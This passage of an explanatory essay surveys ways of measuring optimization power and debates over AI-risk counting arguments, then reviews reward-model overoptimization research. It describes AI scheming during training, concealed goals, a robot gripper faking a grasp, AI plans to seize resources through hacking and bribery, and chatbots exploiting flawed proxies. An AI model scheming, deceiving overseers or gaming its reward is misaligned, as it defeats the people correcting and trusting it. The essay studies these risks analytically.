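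Another commenter worried that enough knowledge would reduce the bits to zero. Someone who knew everything about a tidying robot wouldn't be surprised to find the room tidy, so nothing would count as an optimizer. The reply was that the surprise is measured against what would happen without the robot. If the owner thinks the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy if left alone, a robot that tidies it exerts 11 bits, however well the owner understands robots. The number goes up if the owner becomes surer that the mess would have stayed.

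Anyone who dislikes imaginary worlds could run a controlled experiment, according to this reply, setting up the same mess with and without the robot. This helps, but a room rarely becomes tidy without the robot. If it stays untidy in all 2,048 trials without the robot, the results show only that the baseline probability is probably below about 3 in 2,048. The robot's power is then at least about 9.4 bits, but the trials set no upper limit. The trials also have to differ, perhaps through an open window or a visiting relative, and the experimenter must decide which differences to allow.

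People may also use a baseline without noticing. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggests that an obvious solution already seems likely to us, so we hardly count it as optimization. By that standard, a program that does far better than random noise but worse than a dull person seems to have achieved nothing. He gave this as one reason people said AI had made no progress.

### How finely to divide the outcomes

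A deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so any particular order after a shuffle is a 226-bit event. The person who shuffled the deck has exerted that much optimization power only if this one order ranks above all the others. If someone just wants the red cards on top of the black ones, about one order in 5 × 10¹⁴ qualifies, so success takes 49 bits.

A finer description does not by itself change the number of bits, as long as we add up probabilities instead of counting states. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely, so reaching the best takes 2 bits. If we divide the best outcome into 1,000 variants of equal rank, their probabilities still add up to 1/4, and reaching one of them still takes 2 bits. Counting states would give 1,000 out of 1,003, or about 0.004 bits. Thorstad's Dreamland objection relied on this weakness of counting.

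Some readers still want a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. One pointed to a similar puzzle about entropy. If entropy reflects our uncertainty, an ice cube seems to melt because we become less certain of its state, which can't be right. Another reader suggested Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of something. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone knows about it. This reader was trying to develop a theory in which a system is objectively being optimized when the complexity of its state falls.

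Such a theory would remove the goal as well as the observer's beliefs. Filling a blank drive with random digits makes its contents more complex, even if the owner wanted random digits. The result would still depend on the choice of programming language.

### Choosing the ranking after the fact

A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* proposed handling unknown goals by scoring a system against every possible goal and keeping the highest score. But the commenter noted that we would then tend to conclude that everyone's goal is for the laws of physics to hold, and that everyone is succeeding perfectly.

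A sensible baseline solves the problem in that example. The laws of physics would hold without any optimizer, so keeping them takes 0 bits. A falling leaf is still a problem, because its exact path was extremely improbable and some ranking puts that path at the top.

Yudkowsky's compression test rules out the leaf, because describing such a ranking takes as long as describing the path. In his accounting, we use some of the evidence to show that there is an optimizer at all, some to identify its goal and some to estimate its power. The hypothesis that there is an optimizer has to save more bits than these steps use. Suppose it takes 50 bits to say that a program plays chess to win, and a player making random moves would beat the same opponent one time in 1,024. Each win then saves 10 bits, so five wins recover the 50 bits and a sixth gives a net saving.

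He adds that no simpler account should be enough. We don't need to say that a coin wants to land heads if we can say that it always does. For the same reason, a mind that could follow every part of a human brain might not need the idea that people want things. Yudkowsky accepts that this makes the test depend on what the observer knows.

A reader of his post showed that an improbably good outcome can even be evidence against an optimizer. Suppose we know that any optimizer present would exert at least 100 bits of optimization. An outcome of only 10 bits would then suggest that there is no optimizer, even though an outcome that good had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening without one. To infer an optimizer, we also need to know how likely the outcome would be if there were one.

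### Pressing the right button

Suppose someone has two buttons. One produces the best possible world by her own standards, and the other produces a taco. Pressing either button takes the same finger movement, yet the measure assigns far more bits to the best possible world. The commenter who proposed this example felt that a good measure should also reflect how hard a result is to achieve for a particular agent in a particular place.

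Yudkowsky had answered a similar objection in 2008, when a reader suggested that climbing a single hill should count for less than finding the highest of many peaks. He replied that a problem that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another. A program can now play perfect checkers mechanically, and if ease counted against a player, that program would exert no optimization power. Deep Blue was a single piece of work for its programmers, but the program had to find a win in every game.

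Because the number of bits leaves out effort, however, it can be the same for an easy task and a hard one. Suppose one task is to find the number that must be added to *x* to give *z*, and another is to find values for the variables in a logical formula that make it true. We can arrange for a random guess to have the same chance of success in both, so they take the same number of bits. The first takes only subtraction, whereas nobody knows a fast method for solving every such formula. As the commenter who made this comparison noted, the odds of success by chance reveal little about how sophisticated an algorithm is.

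Readers also argued over exhaustive search, which tries every option and so gets a perfect score given unlimited time. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote *How to measure optimisation power* in 2012, replied that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and the time available. A program that needs ten years will score nothing if someone destroys its computer after one.

Blind search gains little from extra time. If a program tries a billion random options per second, its best result will typically be worth about 39 bits after ten minutes and about 58 after ten years. Running it over 500,000 times as long adds only 19 bits. A system that regularly hits 226-bit targets must be using a method other than guessing, though that method may be as simple as sorting cards.

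Armstrong objected that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that was 10,000 bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he didn't think such an AI was one to fear. Commenters answered that this reflects the problem rather than the AI. If solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99, then 1 bit is enough to get one of those, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01. This defends the measure but also supports Armstrong's point, since we can't tell from the bits alone how much an optimizer will change things.

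### One attempt or many

Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that people use the word "optimizer" for two kinds of process. In what he calls selection, an algorithm constructs many candidates, gets feedback on each and outputs one. We can compare its output with a randomly chosen candidate, so the baseline is fairly objective. His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. The missile flies only one path, so the target it hits is small only in comparison with other paths it might have flown. The missile also may not contain an explicit statement of its target, and then an observer has to infer one.

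Many powerful controllers search through options before acting. A chess program, for example, considers a huge number of moves but can play only one each turn, and it can't take that move back. We can measure how good the system's choice is according to its own model, or how well the choice works in reality. Suppose a planner picks the plan that its model ranks highest out of 1,048,576. By the first measure, it has exerted 20 bits of selection. If the model is badly wrong, the plan may do no better in reality than one picked at random.

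This matters for Bensinger's thought experiment, which draws a plan from all those that really would produce brain emulation. An actual planner doesn't have that list, so it has to search through plans that work in its model, then carry one out in a world that may not behave as the model predicts.

Demski thinks Armstrong's criticisms are technical problems that better formulas could fix, but that his own distinction between selection and control calls for different concepts. He isn't sure where to draw the line, though. He suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system, and says he is probably still somewhat confused.

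### A ranking without distances

A preference ordering isn't always enough to compare two optimizers. Suppose one robot achieves the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise, while another achieves the second best 90% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that we can't say which does better on average without knowing how much better each outcome is than the next.

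Timing is another problem. Suppose one robot makes the room spotless by noon but wrecks it by evening, while another keeps it fairly tidy all day. We can't tell which is the better optimizer from a ranking of states at a given moment. One option considered in the post is to convert each state into bits and add them up over time, but then the best optimizer is just the agent that maximizes a sum of rewards. Alex Altair, a researcher who studies optimization in terms of orderings, replied that he never adds up over time, because only the later state matters. If an agent values the memory of a clean room, that memory is part of its final state.

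Altair thinks optimization requires only an ordering of outcomes, and that utilities are needed when an agent has to choose between gambles. MacDermott and his co-author wanted the size of an improvement to count as well. But utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves every choice the same, so it shouldn't change the amount of optimization either.

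An early proposal by Altair fails this test because it measures how fast expected utility grows relative to its current level. A rise from 1 to 2 is a 100% gain, but if we add 10 to every utility, the same improvement is a rise from 11 to 12, or only about 9%.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to making outcomes as short as possible to describe, in a code that gives better outcomes shorter descriptions. With a suitable code, each extra unit of utility saves exactly one bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that if we measured optimization by the bits saved, doubling all the utilities would double the result.

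MacDermott and his co-author also tried measuring each utility from the worst outcome upward. They asked what fraction of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and then took minus the logarithm. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The best accounts for 4/7 of the total, so reaching it scores 0.81 bits. If we add an outcome with a utility of minus one million and no chance of happening, the best accounts for almost exactly a third, and the score rises to 1.58 bits. An impossible outcome shouldn't make any difference. (They write that such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but under their definition it moves the score up toward Yudkowsky's.)

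### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

Later in 2023, MacDermott and his co-author listed what they wanted from a measure. Let *p* be the baseline distribution, *q* the distribution that the optimizer brings about, and *u* the utility function. They required the following:

1. Small changes in *p*, *q* or *u* make only small changes to the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
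3. Adding a constant to all utilities doesn't change it either.
4. The score is zero if expected utility is the same under *q* as under *p*.
5. A higher expected utility always gets a higher score.
6. If the optimizer brings about one distribution with probability *λ* and another otherwise, its score is the average of their scores, weighted in the same way.

They also wanted the measure to be interesting and not weird, which they left informal. They proved that a measure meets the first six conditions only if it has the form

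$$\mathrm{OP}(p,q,u) = c\,\big(E_q[u] - E_p[u]\big)$$

where *E* is the expected value and *c* is a positive number that may depend on *p* and *u* but not on *q*. Condition 6 makes the score an average of scores for single outcomes. By condition 5, those scores must rank every gamble exactly as *u* does. A standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that they are just *u* with a different zero and unit, and condition 4 fixes the zero. The result is the gain in expected utility with a new unit. MacDermott and his co-author took this as moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all six conditions and still be interesting.

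Yudkowsky's measure fails condition 5. Suppose again that the outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An optimizer that always gets 3 scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, because two of the three outcomes are at least that good. One with an even chance of getting 0 or 4 scores either 0 or log₂ 3 bits, which averages 0.79 bits. The gamble scores higher, although its expected utility is only 2.

Its average score is also positive when the optimizer does nothing. Under the baseline, the three outcomes are equally likely, and the average score is 0.72 bits. With a very large number of equally likely and strictly ranked outcomes, the average would be about 1.44 bits. Altair avoids this by measuring the difference between two states, so staying in the same state scores zero.

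The proposals fail different conditions, according to MacDermott and his co-author:

| Measure | Conditions it fails |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's improbability | 1, 4 and 5 |
| The version weighted by utility | 1, 4 and 5 |
| Altair's proportional growth | 3 |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | 6 |

### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, suggested giving up condition 6. His proposal starts with a measure of disturbance, or how far an action moves the world from its baseline, without regard to any goal. The amount of optimization is then the smallest disturbance that would achieve an expected utility at least as high. If KL divergence measures the disturbance, this gives

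$$\mathrm{OP} = \min_{r\,:\,E_r[u]\,\ge\,E_q[u]} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p)$$

where *r* ranges over all distributions that do at least as well as *q*. (Garrabrant's version puts *p* and *r* in the opposite order, which makes the score infinite when an optimizer is certain to get the single best outcome. The order here gives a finite score.)

The optimizer that always gets 3 has moved the world by log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. But it could have reached the same expected utility by shifting the odds to about 16%, 36% and 48% for the three outcomes, which takes only 0.12 bits. Its score is therefore 0.12, and the rest of the disturbance was unnecessary. The gamble between 0 and 4 scores zero, because its expected utility is below the baseline's. A fuller version of the measure gives the gamble a negative score.

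If an optimizer always hits its target, the least disturbance equals Yudkowsky's optimization power. Neither counts the extra 5 bits that came from forcing the five spare switches into a pattern. If an optimizer hits the 20-bit target only half the time, Yudkowsky's measure averages 10 bits, while the least disturbance is 9 bits.

Garrabrant's proposal therefore sets a minimum disturbance, and the argument from narrow targets is incomplete without a reason to expect capable optimizers to go far above it. A wasteful optimizer might do so through clumsiness, and a careful one might because extra disturbance makes success more certain or because its available methods are coarse. The minimum is also taken over all possible distributions, including ones that no available action could produce, so the smallest disturbance an agent could cause may be much larger. How much larger depends on the physical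 world and the agent's tools, which the formula doesn't cover.

Nor is an optimizer that stays at the floor necessarily harmless, since entering a weapon's launch code might involve no wasted disturbance at all.

### Robustness instead of improbability

In 2020, Alex Flint proposed a definition that doesn't need a baseline. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to end up in a small set of target configurations from a much wider range of starting points, even when something disturbs it along the way. For example, a ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side and returns after a nudge.

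How improbable an outcome is does not determine how robustly it is reached. Someone who knows about the bowl expects the ball to reach the bottom, so its arrival there counts for almost no bits. Someone who enters the right ten-digit code exerts about 33 bits of optimization relative to random typing, but one wrong digit would have made the attempt fail. If the disturbances include people trying to switch a machine off, robustness is the more worrying property.

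Flint's definition also has unresolved problems. It doesn't say how small the target set has to be, and it doesn't give a single number for how much optimization takes place. It includes epidemics, which spread robustly but call for very different precautions from AI. Critics also pointed out that a program can find a function's minimum by solving an equation directly, without moving toward the answer step by step.

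Altair defines optimization as the movement of a system's state up an ordering over time, and measures that movement in bits. In one of his examples, space probes land all over a planet hidden by clouds, then roll together into clusters. The clustering seems remarkable until the observers learn that the surface is covered in craters. The probes follow the same paths either way, but the number of bits depends on whether the observers knew about the craters when they chose their baseline.

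### What the argument needs from the count

Several of these flaws hardly affect the argument about hard-to-attain states, because it concerns tasks that either succeed or fail. If success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, expected utility is just the probability of success. Yudkowsky's measure, Garrabrant's measure and expected utility then agree on which of two optimizers does better, as long as neither does worse than the baseline. The task is also specified in advance, so nobody can invent the ranking afterward. The bit or so that Yudkowsky's measure gives for doing nothing is negligible when the target is hundreds of bits.

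The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. If atoms fell into place at random, a bicycle would be almost impossible to attain, yet factories make bicycles every day without endangering the world. Suppose instead that human researchers, left to themselves, would have a 1 in 10 chance of inventing fast brain emulation within a century. Inventing it would then take about 3.3 bits, less than winning four coin tosses in a row. For bicycles to count as easy and emulation as hard, the baseline has to include people, factories and existing knowledge. Emulation is then hard because of what those people and factories can't yet do. That may well be a good reason to expect danger, but it is a claim about capabilities and resources, and the number of bits adds little to it.

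Bensinger's claim that most successful plans would kill everyone depends on how the thought experiment weights the plans, not on the number of bits. Choosing those weights is much like choosing a baseline. Someone who measures a robot's optimization power can at least see what happens in the room without the robot, but no such experiment shows how to weight all possible plans for inventing brain emulation.

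How coarsely we describe the world affects the conclusion more than the premises. If we describe it atom by atom, almost any action, even a sneeze, eventually disturbs everything. The conclusion is therefore a warning only if the description picks out things people care about.

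## Do an AI's plans resemble random successful plans?

Training makes an AI likely to write some plans and very unlikely to write others. We can learn about the AI from Bensinger's random draw only if the draw resembles the AI's own distribution of plans in the ways that matter for safety.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that current machine learning will produce something more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilization of people like the mathematician John von Neumann. A footnote concedes that neither is a particularly good approximation, so the claim is only that the first comparison is less misleading. The essay's reason is that developers are building powerful general search processes, while human plans are safe because of complicated machinery in the human brain. Raising an AI like a child wouldn't supply that machinery, since children aren't blank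 slates.

One objection is that language models learn from human writing. No human has killed everyone, so a plan that did so would be a poor imitation of a human plan. Bensinger replies that a system can model people without being like them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being a cloud. He expects most successful imitators to be alien optimization processes that happen to be good at imitation.

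He may be right about what goes on inside such a system, but his argument is about plans. If an alien process writes the plan that a careful engineer would have written, the plan is as safe as the engineer's. The reply has more force for tasks that nobody has done. No human text contains a working plan for fast brain emulation, so at some point the imitator has to go beyond what it has read. (Bensinger says it isn't obvious to him that systems like GPT can scale that far.)

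### Counting what training could have produced

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against a similar claim about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. The claim, which they take from a report by Carlsmith, is that training is more likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal, because many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme and only a few would make it behave well for its own sake.

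Belrose and Pope construct a parallel argument with a false conclusion. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained a neural network on 992 examples of adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such sums, and almost every function that gets the 992 examples right gets nearly all the others wrong. If training picked one of these functions at random, the chance of getting more than half of the remaining sums right would start with about 185 million zeros after the decimal point. Getting that many right would take over 600 million bits of optimization. Yet trained networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

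Other researchers deliberately produced networks that fail on new examples by rewarding them for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones, and their internal settings were often close to those of networks that worked. Ordinary training avoids such networks, even though they exist. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't infer what training will produce by counting the possibilities of each kind, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

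Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that counting gives the right answer about addition if you count a network's possible settings instead of functions. Suppose the settings amount to 1,000 bits. If the rule for addition takes 100 of them, the other 900 can take any values, so 2⁹⁰⁰ combinations of settings produce the rule. If a table that memorizes the examples takes 600 bits, only 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations produce the table. The simple rule is therefore far more common, even though the functions that fail vastly outnumber it.

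Byrnes also thinks the comparison with addition doesn't hold for an AI that can scheme well. A network that has only memorized its examples can be detected because it gets new sums wrong. But an AI that understands its situation can serve almost any goal by giving the right answers until training is over, so good answers don't reveal which goal it has. He accepts that this doesn't apply to systems that can't scheme, and that deception takes extra computation, which is some evidence against it.

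His reply saves a version of the argument, but that version depends mostly on the weights. Another commenter compared the argument with a lottery, where counting the losing tickets is enough to show that a ticket will probably lose, because every ticket has the same chance. If training favors some goals over others, we have to know which ones. The commenter also imagined a coin that lands heads in 600 of 1,000 flips. Almost every possible value for the coin's bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is close to 60%.

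### A hospital that never operates

Belrose and Pope give another example, in which a hospital's software gets a number of surgical plans from a language model, scores each by its estimated likelihood of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. The result depends on both the scores and the plans the language model tends to write. If the software scores an enormous number of plans, Belrose and Pope expect it to pick something like telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to pick blackmailing the hospital's managers, because they see no reason why a classifier trained on past lawsuits would give blackmail an extreme score.

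This is a good reason to doubt that heavy selection always leads to cunning plans. But Bensinger's draw includes only plans that work, which excludes those that merely fool a classifier. His thought experiment is closer to training in which an agent tries a task many times and gets a reward when an independent test shows that it succeeded.

Belrose and Pope also describe such training in terms of Bayes' theorem. If developers penalize the agent for moving away from the original language model, that model acts as the prior and rewards as evidence about what to do. If they reward the agent for varied behavior instead, the prior is uniform over all possible actions. Each extra step then makes a plan less probable, which is much closer to Bensinger's draw weighted by length. So the training method partly determines whether an agent starts from human writing or from something more random.

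### Airplanes with open windows

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, complained that most arguments for an AI catastrophe rely on "fuzzy, abstract concepts like optimization power or general intelligence or goals" and on toy thought experiments. He wasn't sure how much such arguments should count as evidence. He added that he wasn't a technical researcher, that his objections weren't decisive, and that AI safety still looked more promising than most other things people could work on.

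Optimization power is well defined once someone has chosen a baseline and a ranking. The charge of vagueness applies better to the distribution over plans, which the argument depends on but nobody has specified for a real system.

Garfinkel made the point more concretely in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Most possible ways of building an airplane leave at least one window open. With 100 windows, only one arrangement in about 10³⁰ has them all closed, yet airplane makers hit this 100-bit target every time. Similarly, most possible preferences about the matter in a room would lead someone to tear everything in it apart, but evolution didn't give people such preferences. Garfinkel argues that to predict what a technology will be like, we have to ask whether the process that creates it tends toward benign designs.

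He gives two reasons to think that AI development is. First, if progress is gradual, developers will notice harmful tendencies while systems are still weak. Second, an AI's goals develop along with its abilities. A cleaning robot rewarded only for reducing dust would start tearing up the couch long before it could overpower anyone, and its makers would have to correct it before it was worth selling.

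Garfinkel also considers how this could fail. A city-planning AI might be good enough to look trustworthy while its plans had flaws that were hard to see. Training might also give a system goals that match the intended ones only in familiar surroundings, and the system might hide the difference. He answers that clumsy attempts at deception should come before skilled ones, as they do with children. He mentions a robotic gripper that had already learned to look as if it were holding an object when it wasn't. He agrees that this is less reassuring if progress is sudden.

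An open window on an airplane is also easy for anyone to see, while the danger in an AI's plan may not be. A developer can reject a plan as dangerous only if someone recognizes the danger. Bensinger points out that almost everything people want from an AI doing new science lies outside the situations it was trained on.

Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares counting arguments about AI with creationist ones. Creationists count the possible proteins, observe that hardly any work, and conclude that working proteins couldn't have arisen by chance. But evolution doesn't draw proteins at random. The comparison is an objection to counting all possible plans, though less clearly an objection to counting only those that succeed. Natural selection favors whatever helps an organism reproduce, whether it harms other animals, as snake venom does, or feeds them, as milk does.

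### The argument in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the two sides agreed on more than their titles suggest. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, posted that May, concludes that "random" has no meaning until we know how the sampling works, and illustrates this with a classic puzzle. If we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle with its corners on the edge, then draw a random line across the circle, how likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random. It is 1/2 if we choose a random point along a random radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

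A commenter objected that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any way of dividing them up. The post's author replied that this is another counting argument, now applied to the ways of dividing up the possibilities. The author suggested that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs easily.

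The same commenter illustrated the idea with numbers made up on the spot. A random network with superhuman intelligence would have an almost infinitesimal chance of being friendly. Starting from a model trained on existing data might raise that to about 20%, and further training to about 50%. On this view, almost all the work is finding out how the details of training change the odds. The author accepted that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the less it resembles how developers train AI. That seems right, and the two sides then disagree mainly about training.

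*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for offering no testable theory to support their claim that current methods will produce AIs with alien preferences. An AI's plans are easier to inspect than its preferences, especially now that AI agents write long plans in human language.

Being able to read a plan doesn't make it safe. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, expects the reasoning behind an advanced AI's plans to be alien but the overall goals and main steps to be clear. The AI would try to gain resources and protect itself, at first most likely through hacking, bribery and impersonation. People do all of these things and write about them, so an AI could learn them from human text.

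Long plans also have more chances to depart from human ones. Suppose each step has a 99.9% chance of being something a person might do. If the steps are independent, a 1,000-step plan has only about a 37% chance of consisting entirely of such steps. Most odd steps would be harmless, but the outcome of a plan that is 99.9% human in its wording and methods could still depend on the one step that isn't.

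### Where the plans came from, and which ones work

Bayes' theorem, applied earlier to plans that seize resources, also shows how the source of the plans and selection for success combine to determine how often successful plans are alien, or unlike anything a person would propose. Let *S* again mean that a plan succeeds, and let *A* mean that it is alien. The odds that a successful plan is alien are the odds that any plan from the source is alien, multiplied by how many times more likely alien plans are to succeed than other plans.

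As a made-up example, suppose an AI writes a billion plans for a hard task, of which 99.9% are human-like and the other million are alien. If one in a million human-like plans succeeds and one in 100 alien plans does, there are 999 human-like successes and 10,000 alien ones. About 91% of the successful plans are then alien, even though almost all the plans the AI wrote were human-like.

If we swap the success rates, nearly ten million human-like plans succeed and only one alien plan does. The table shows these two cases and two in between.

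| Alien share of all plans | Human-like plans that succeed | Alien plans that succeed | Alien share of successful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00001% |

The successful plans from a benign source are therefore still mostly human-like if human-like plans work nearly as well as alien ones, or if alien plans are rare enough to offset their higher success rate. If 99.9% of the source's plans are human-like, alien plans make up most of the successes only if they are more than 999 times as likely to work.

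An easy target guarantees some protection against alien plans. As with the earlier ceiling on harm, the alien share of successful plans can't exceed *P*(*A*)/*P*(*S*). Suppose one in 1,000 of the AI's plans is alien and one in 32 succeeds, so success takes 5 bits measured against the AI's own plans. Then at most 3.2% of the successful plans can be alien, however well alien plans work. At about 10 bits, the limit reaches 100% and no longer guarantees any protection. As the target gets harder, the makeup of the successful plans can therefore depend more on what works and less on where the plans came from.

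Whether alien plans make up a larger share of successful plans as tasks get harder depends on how the success rates change. If a harder task makes human-like and alien plans both a thousand times less likely to work, the alien share stays the same. But suppose a task has several stages, and human-like plans have a 50% chance of getting through each one, compared with 70% for alien plans. If alien plans are 0.1% of the total at the start, they are 54% of those left after 21 stages and 99.9% after 40. If human-like plans had the advantage instead, extra stages would reduce the alien share.

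Human-like plans could be more or less likely than alien ones to succeed at a task like brain emulation. Alien plans might work where people's usual methods have failed, but human-like plans fit a world that people built, where suppliers, laboratories and colleagues know how to help.

An alien plan also needn't be deadly. If half of the successful alien plans in the first example and 1% of the successful human-like ones would kill everyone, about 46% of all successful plans would. If the figure were 1% for both, a plan's source wouldn't affect the risk.

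These percentages also describe only plans that succeed. An AI that wrote one plan and carried it out would almost certainly write a human-like plan and fail. Its chance of writing an alien plan that succeeded would be about 1 in 100,000. To get one success of any kind, it would need about 91,000 attempts on average, including about 90 alien plans that failed. If those attempts happened in the open, people would probably have plenty of warning, as Garfinkel expects. If the AI tested its plans in its own model of the world, people might see only the one it chose.

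### What developers could measure

Several facts about training would do much to settle the dispute: how often a model proposes alien plans before anyone selects for success, whether those plans work more often, and whether their advantage grows as the tasks get harder. Developers could estimate the first by sampling plans for hard tasks and having experts read them.

The answer also depends on how far training on results moves a model away from what it learned from human writing. Each round makes successful kinds of plan more common, so a source that began as 99.9% human-like may not stay that way. How far the model moves depends on how strongly developers penalize drift, and on whether they reward results alone or also check the model's methods.

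Developers can measure all of this on moderately difficult tasks, but very hard tasks would require far more attempts. If one human-like plan in a million works, observing even ten successes would take about ten million attempts, each with a reliable test of whether it had worked. For fast brain emulation, developers would have to extrapolate from easier tasks, where human-like plans may still succeed often enough to hide any advantage that alien plans have on harder ones.

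## Does stronger optimization measurably damage what the target leaves out?

Nobody can yet test Bensinger's claim on fast brain emulation, but researchers can apply more optimization to an easier target and see what else changes. Some have increased the optimization toward a fixed target, while others have varied the instructions, permissions or model on a fixed task.

### Picking the best of a thousand answers

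Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. It is a proxy for people's preferences, since it has learned from a limited number of comparisons. The simplest way to optimize against it is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the chatbot writes *n* answers to a prompt and the user gets only the one the reward model scores highest.

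We can calculate exactly how far this moves the answers from the chatbot's usual ones. Let *x* be the chance that a fresh answer from the chatbot would score lower than a given answer. If there are no ties, a single answer's *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of *n* draws has the probability density *nx*^(*n*−1), so the KL divergence in nats is

$$\int_0^1 n x^{n-1} \ln\left(n x^{n-1}\right) dx = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

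For *n* = 1,000, this comes to about 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. (An answer that always came from the top thousandth would take 10 bits, but the best of 1,000 random answers falls in the top thousandth only about 63% of the time.)

Checking whether the selected answers are better requires knowing their true quality, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used the labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized chatbots against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

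The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

RL is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot itself to earn more reward. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the method and the proxy, and a score of zero is the chatbot's average before optimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, or about 14 bits.

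According to the formulas, optimization eventually does more harm than good, but only well past the point where the gold score peaks. Under best-of-*n*, the gold score returns to zero at four times the divergence of the peak. If the peak came at *n* = 1,000, the chatbot would have to write about 50 billion answers per prompt before the selected one was no better than average. With reinforcement learning, the score returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

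Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow normal distributions with the same variance. Then half of any gain in the proxy score is a real gain in the gold score, however hard one selects. The gold score can fall only if the errors follow some other distribution or depend on the answers.

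A larger chatbot did not make the problem worse. One with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Improving the proxy helped more, since larger proxies and those trained on more comparisons generally led to higher gold scores.

Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-*n* for a similar result. A change in the chatbot's answers that the reward ignores adds divergence without adding reward, much as forcing the five spare switches into a pattern added 5 bits. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change could alter behavior a lot.

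### How much optimization the data can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, and the reinforcement learning formula fit them well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer.

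Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The optimizer has *M* comparisons between answers and a KL budget of *K* nats, and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The expected gain in true reward is then at most

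$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, the bound stops rising. Each doubling of the data therefore supports roughly one more bit of optimization.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-*n* with *n* up to 8,192. The highest gold score achievable with each proxy grew roughly with the square root of ln *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. With noise-free labels, this rule accounted for 97–99% of the variation, although ln *M* itself fit almost as well for the smallest proxy. By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would support about 9 more bits of optimization.

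The proof also shows that extra optimization never lowers the expected true reward if the proxy scores each answer by its average true reward, given everything in the data. The expected true reward then equals the expected proxy score, so raising one raises the other. An answer that no comparison covers gets only an average score, so optimization doesn't favor it. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured therefore depends on proxies that overrate some answers, which the chatbot gives more often as optimization gets stronger.

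### Huge scores from tiny changes

Developers often penalize a chatbot's KL divergence from its original version, to keep it from giving answers that the proxy scores inaccurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows.

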